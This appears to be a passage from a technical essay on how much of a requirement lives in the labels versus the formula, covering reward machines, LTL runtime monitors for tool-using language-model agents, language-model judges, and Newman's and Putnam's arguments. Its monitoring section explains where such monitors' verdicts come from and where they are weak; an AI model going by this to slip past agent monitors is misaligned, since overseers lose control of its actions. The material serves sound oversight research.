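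Histories of length $|S|u^2$ are enough, and longer ones rule out no more candidates. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most $|S|u^2$ combinations of environment state, true machine state and candidate machine state. A longer history therefore repeats a combination, and removing the steps between the repeats doesn't change whether the candidate is ruled out. For a grid of 16 cells and a machine with four states, this length is 256, but a length of 9 was enough in the experiments.

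In a task where a robot patrols four rooms in order, 36 solutions remained, differing only in the six ways of naming the machine's states and the six ways of naming the labels. A pickup and delivery task left 12 solutions, which also differed only in names. Shorter histories were much less informative, and at length 3 more than 150,000 solutions fitted the delivery task. The learner can narrow these down by asking about pairs of longer histories on which about half of the remaining candidates disagree. In the delivery task, this led to the correct solutions in all 15 trials by length 12.

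The recovery works because the labels are memoryless. If a label could track the machine's state, a single-state machine would explain the expert's behaviour equally well. No amount of behavioural data could then show whether the memory was in the machine or in the labels.

A high reward also doesn't show that a learner has found the right division between the labels and the machine. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a network to learn both together from observations and rewards. Their agents did about equally well whether the machine had 5 states or 30. They also gave the network the correct number of labels, which they call unrealistic for many applications.

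### "The tool was called" and "the reply is acceptable"

Monitoring of language-model agents, which can call tools such as search or email, is an area where labels differ widely in how much they contain. Let $c$ mean that the agent calls the tool that checks a recipient's address, and $s$ that it calls the tool that sends an email. The formula

$$(\neg s\;\mathcal U\;c) \vee \Box\neg s$$

requires the agent to check an address before it sends its first email. A program can read both labels from a log, and the formula contains the rule about their order. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses checks of this type, extended to the parameters of tool calls, and needs no language model to reach a verdict. It gives an example of two runs that end in the same correct answer but take different steps, a difference that a check of the answers alone would miss.

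Now let $a$ mean that the agent sends a reply and $g$ that the reply is acceptable, and let a language model judge whether $g$ holds. If the company completely changes its policy on replies, the formula $\Box(a \to g)$ stays the same and only the judge's instructions change. The label $g$ is computable, past-only and based on what the log records, but almost the whole requirement is in the judge.

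Some recent systems combine the two approaches and make the division visible. *Lean4Agent* (2026) states conditions in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, wherever Lean can decide them. It uses Python programs for some others, such as whether a web link works, and a language-model judge for conditions defined only in ordinary language. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits each policy clause into three parts, which cover where data and actions may be, in what order and within what time things must happen, and what a text may contain. Each part has its own monitor, and the combined verdict records where it came from.

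*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep the labels simple. In its experiments, language models used as labeling functions were very effective at judging individual propositions but had more trouble with temporal constraints. The experiments presented seven temporal patterns in informal language, in precise language, and in precise language with the LTL formula, and no version reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns. This suggests that the model should judge one simple statement at a time, with a formula handling the order of events. The results don't show that a model can reliably judge a statement as broad as "the reply is acceptable", which may combine a dozen conditions.

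Many tools now generate the formula automatically, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists six that produce LTL. But a translation into LTL only helps if something determines when the labels hold, and the log must contain the information needed to do that. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined recorded runs from existing security benchmarks and concluded that what the runs record matters as much for the value of monitoring as the expressive power of the specification language.

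Labels can also carry part of a requirement when the logic lacks a feature needed to express it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a monitor called TemporalGuard that converts conversation messages into yes/no labels and checks them with a logic about the past. This logic has no arithmetic, so it cannot directly express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window. A designer could add a label for "the rate is too high", but the labeling function would then do the counting.

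### Newman's objection and Putnam's rock

Philosophers met the same problem in two older disputes. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this is almost no knowledge. If the relations can be anything, any collection with the right number of members has any given structure, because one can always define relations that fit. So if we know only that some relation with this structure exists, we know only how many things there are.

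The eight traces of the three-step courier make this exact for labels. Suppose there is one yes/no label at each free step, different traces always get different label sequences, and we know the formula but not the labeling. If the labels can be arbitrary, a formula that accepts four label sequences could express any requirement that exactly four traces meet. The formula then determines only the number of acceptable traces, which has nine possible values, from zero to eight. The table shows what happens when the labeling must meet stricter conditions.

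| What the label may depend on | Possible labelings | Kinds of requirement that a formula can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| fixed in advance as $d$ | 1 | 256 |
| the current position | 2 | 136 |
| the positions so far | 128 | 21 |
| the whole trace | 40,320 | 9 |

If a label depends only on the current position, the one uncertainty is whether it means "docked" or "not docked". Past-only labels can swap the two positions separately after every prefix, so many more requirements become equivalent. The past-only condition therefore reduces Newman's problem but leaves most of it, and only fixing what the labels mean removes it.

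Hilary Putnam argued similarly in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton that takes no input. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B for seven minutes. The rock is in a slightly different physical state in each minute. If we define "A" as the rock's state in minute 1, 3, 5 or 7 and "B" as its state in minute 2, 4 or 6, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton. In the same way, a designer who has a single log of the courier's movements can choose labels afterwards that make almost any formula true on it.

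David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a rock implements an automaton only if the mapping would also give the automaton's correct next state if the rock had been in a different state. Putnam's mapping covers only the seven states that occurred. By the same reasoning, a labeling function must also give the intended values on traces that nobody has observed, and a label fitted to one log fails this condition.

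Requiring a label to be defined for every possible trace does not rule out the label "this trace meets the requirement", which is defined for all of them. Chalmers found that counterfactuals alone were not enough for automata either, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached would still implement every automaton without inputs. He therefore also required a system's state to consist of separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation's state.

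Similarly, each label should have a meaning that doesn't depend on what the designer wants. If the courier's owner replaces Parity by Finiteness, $d$ still means "docked", but a label defined as "meets the requirement" changes its values. This is why the labels should be fixed before the requirement, as they are in the definition of expressiveness that compares formalisms separately for every $L$ in $C$.

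### No neutral measure of length

The length of a formula or program depends on the language it is written in. If a programming language had a built-in command that checks Frequency, the labeling function for $f$ would be a single word. Measuring description length therefore seems to bring back the original problem, with built-in commands in place of labels. With a language-model judge, for example, the instruction "decide whether the reply is acceptable" is short because the model already learned in training most of what "acceptable" has to convey.

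A standard theorem about description length answers part of the objection. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same task differ in length by at most a constant $c$ that does not depend on the task, because one can write a translator from either language into the other. The constant can be large, so the comparison may be uninformative for a single short requirement. But when many requirements share labels, one translator serves for all of them. A translator of 100,000 bits adds at most 10 bits per requirement to the average over 10,000 requirements.

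No language can give every requirement a short description. In any language, fewer than 1,024 requirements can have descriptions shorter than ten bits. If a designer must choose the language before knowing the requirements, a special command for Frequency helps only if Frequency is one of them. Giving the operators different symbols changes a formula's length by at most a constant factor, so LTL's formulas for Parity over $d$ still grow with the horizon.

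The theorem is less helpful for a language-model judge, because the model is the language and a translator would have to include everything the model has learned about acceptable replies. The reuse test still works, since it only counts how many new requirements have short formulas over the existing labels. It is not neutral either, because the result depends on who writes the new requirements. Someone who knows the labels can easily pick requirements that fit them, so the requirements should come from people who have not seen the labels.
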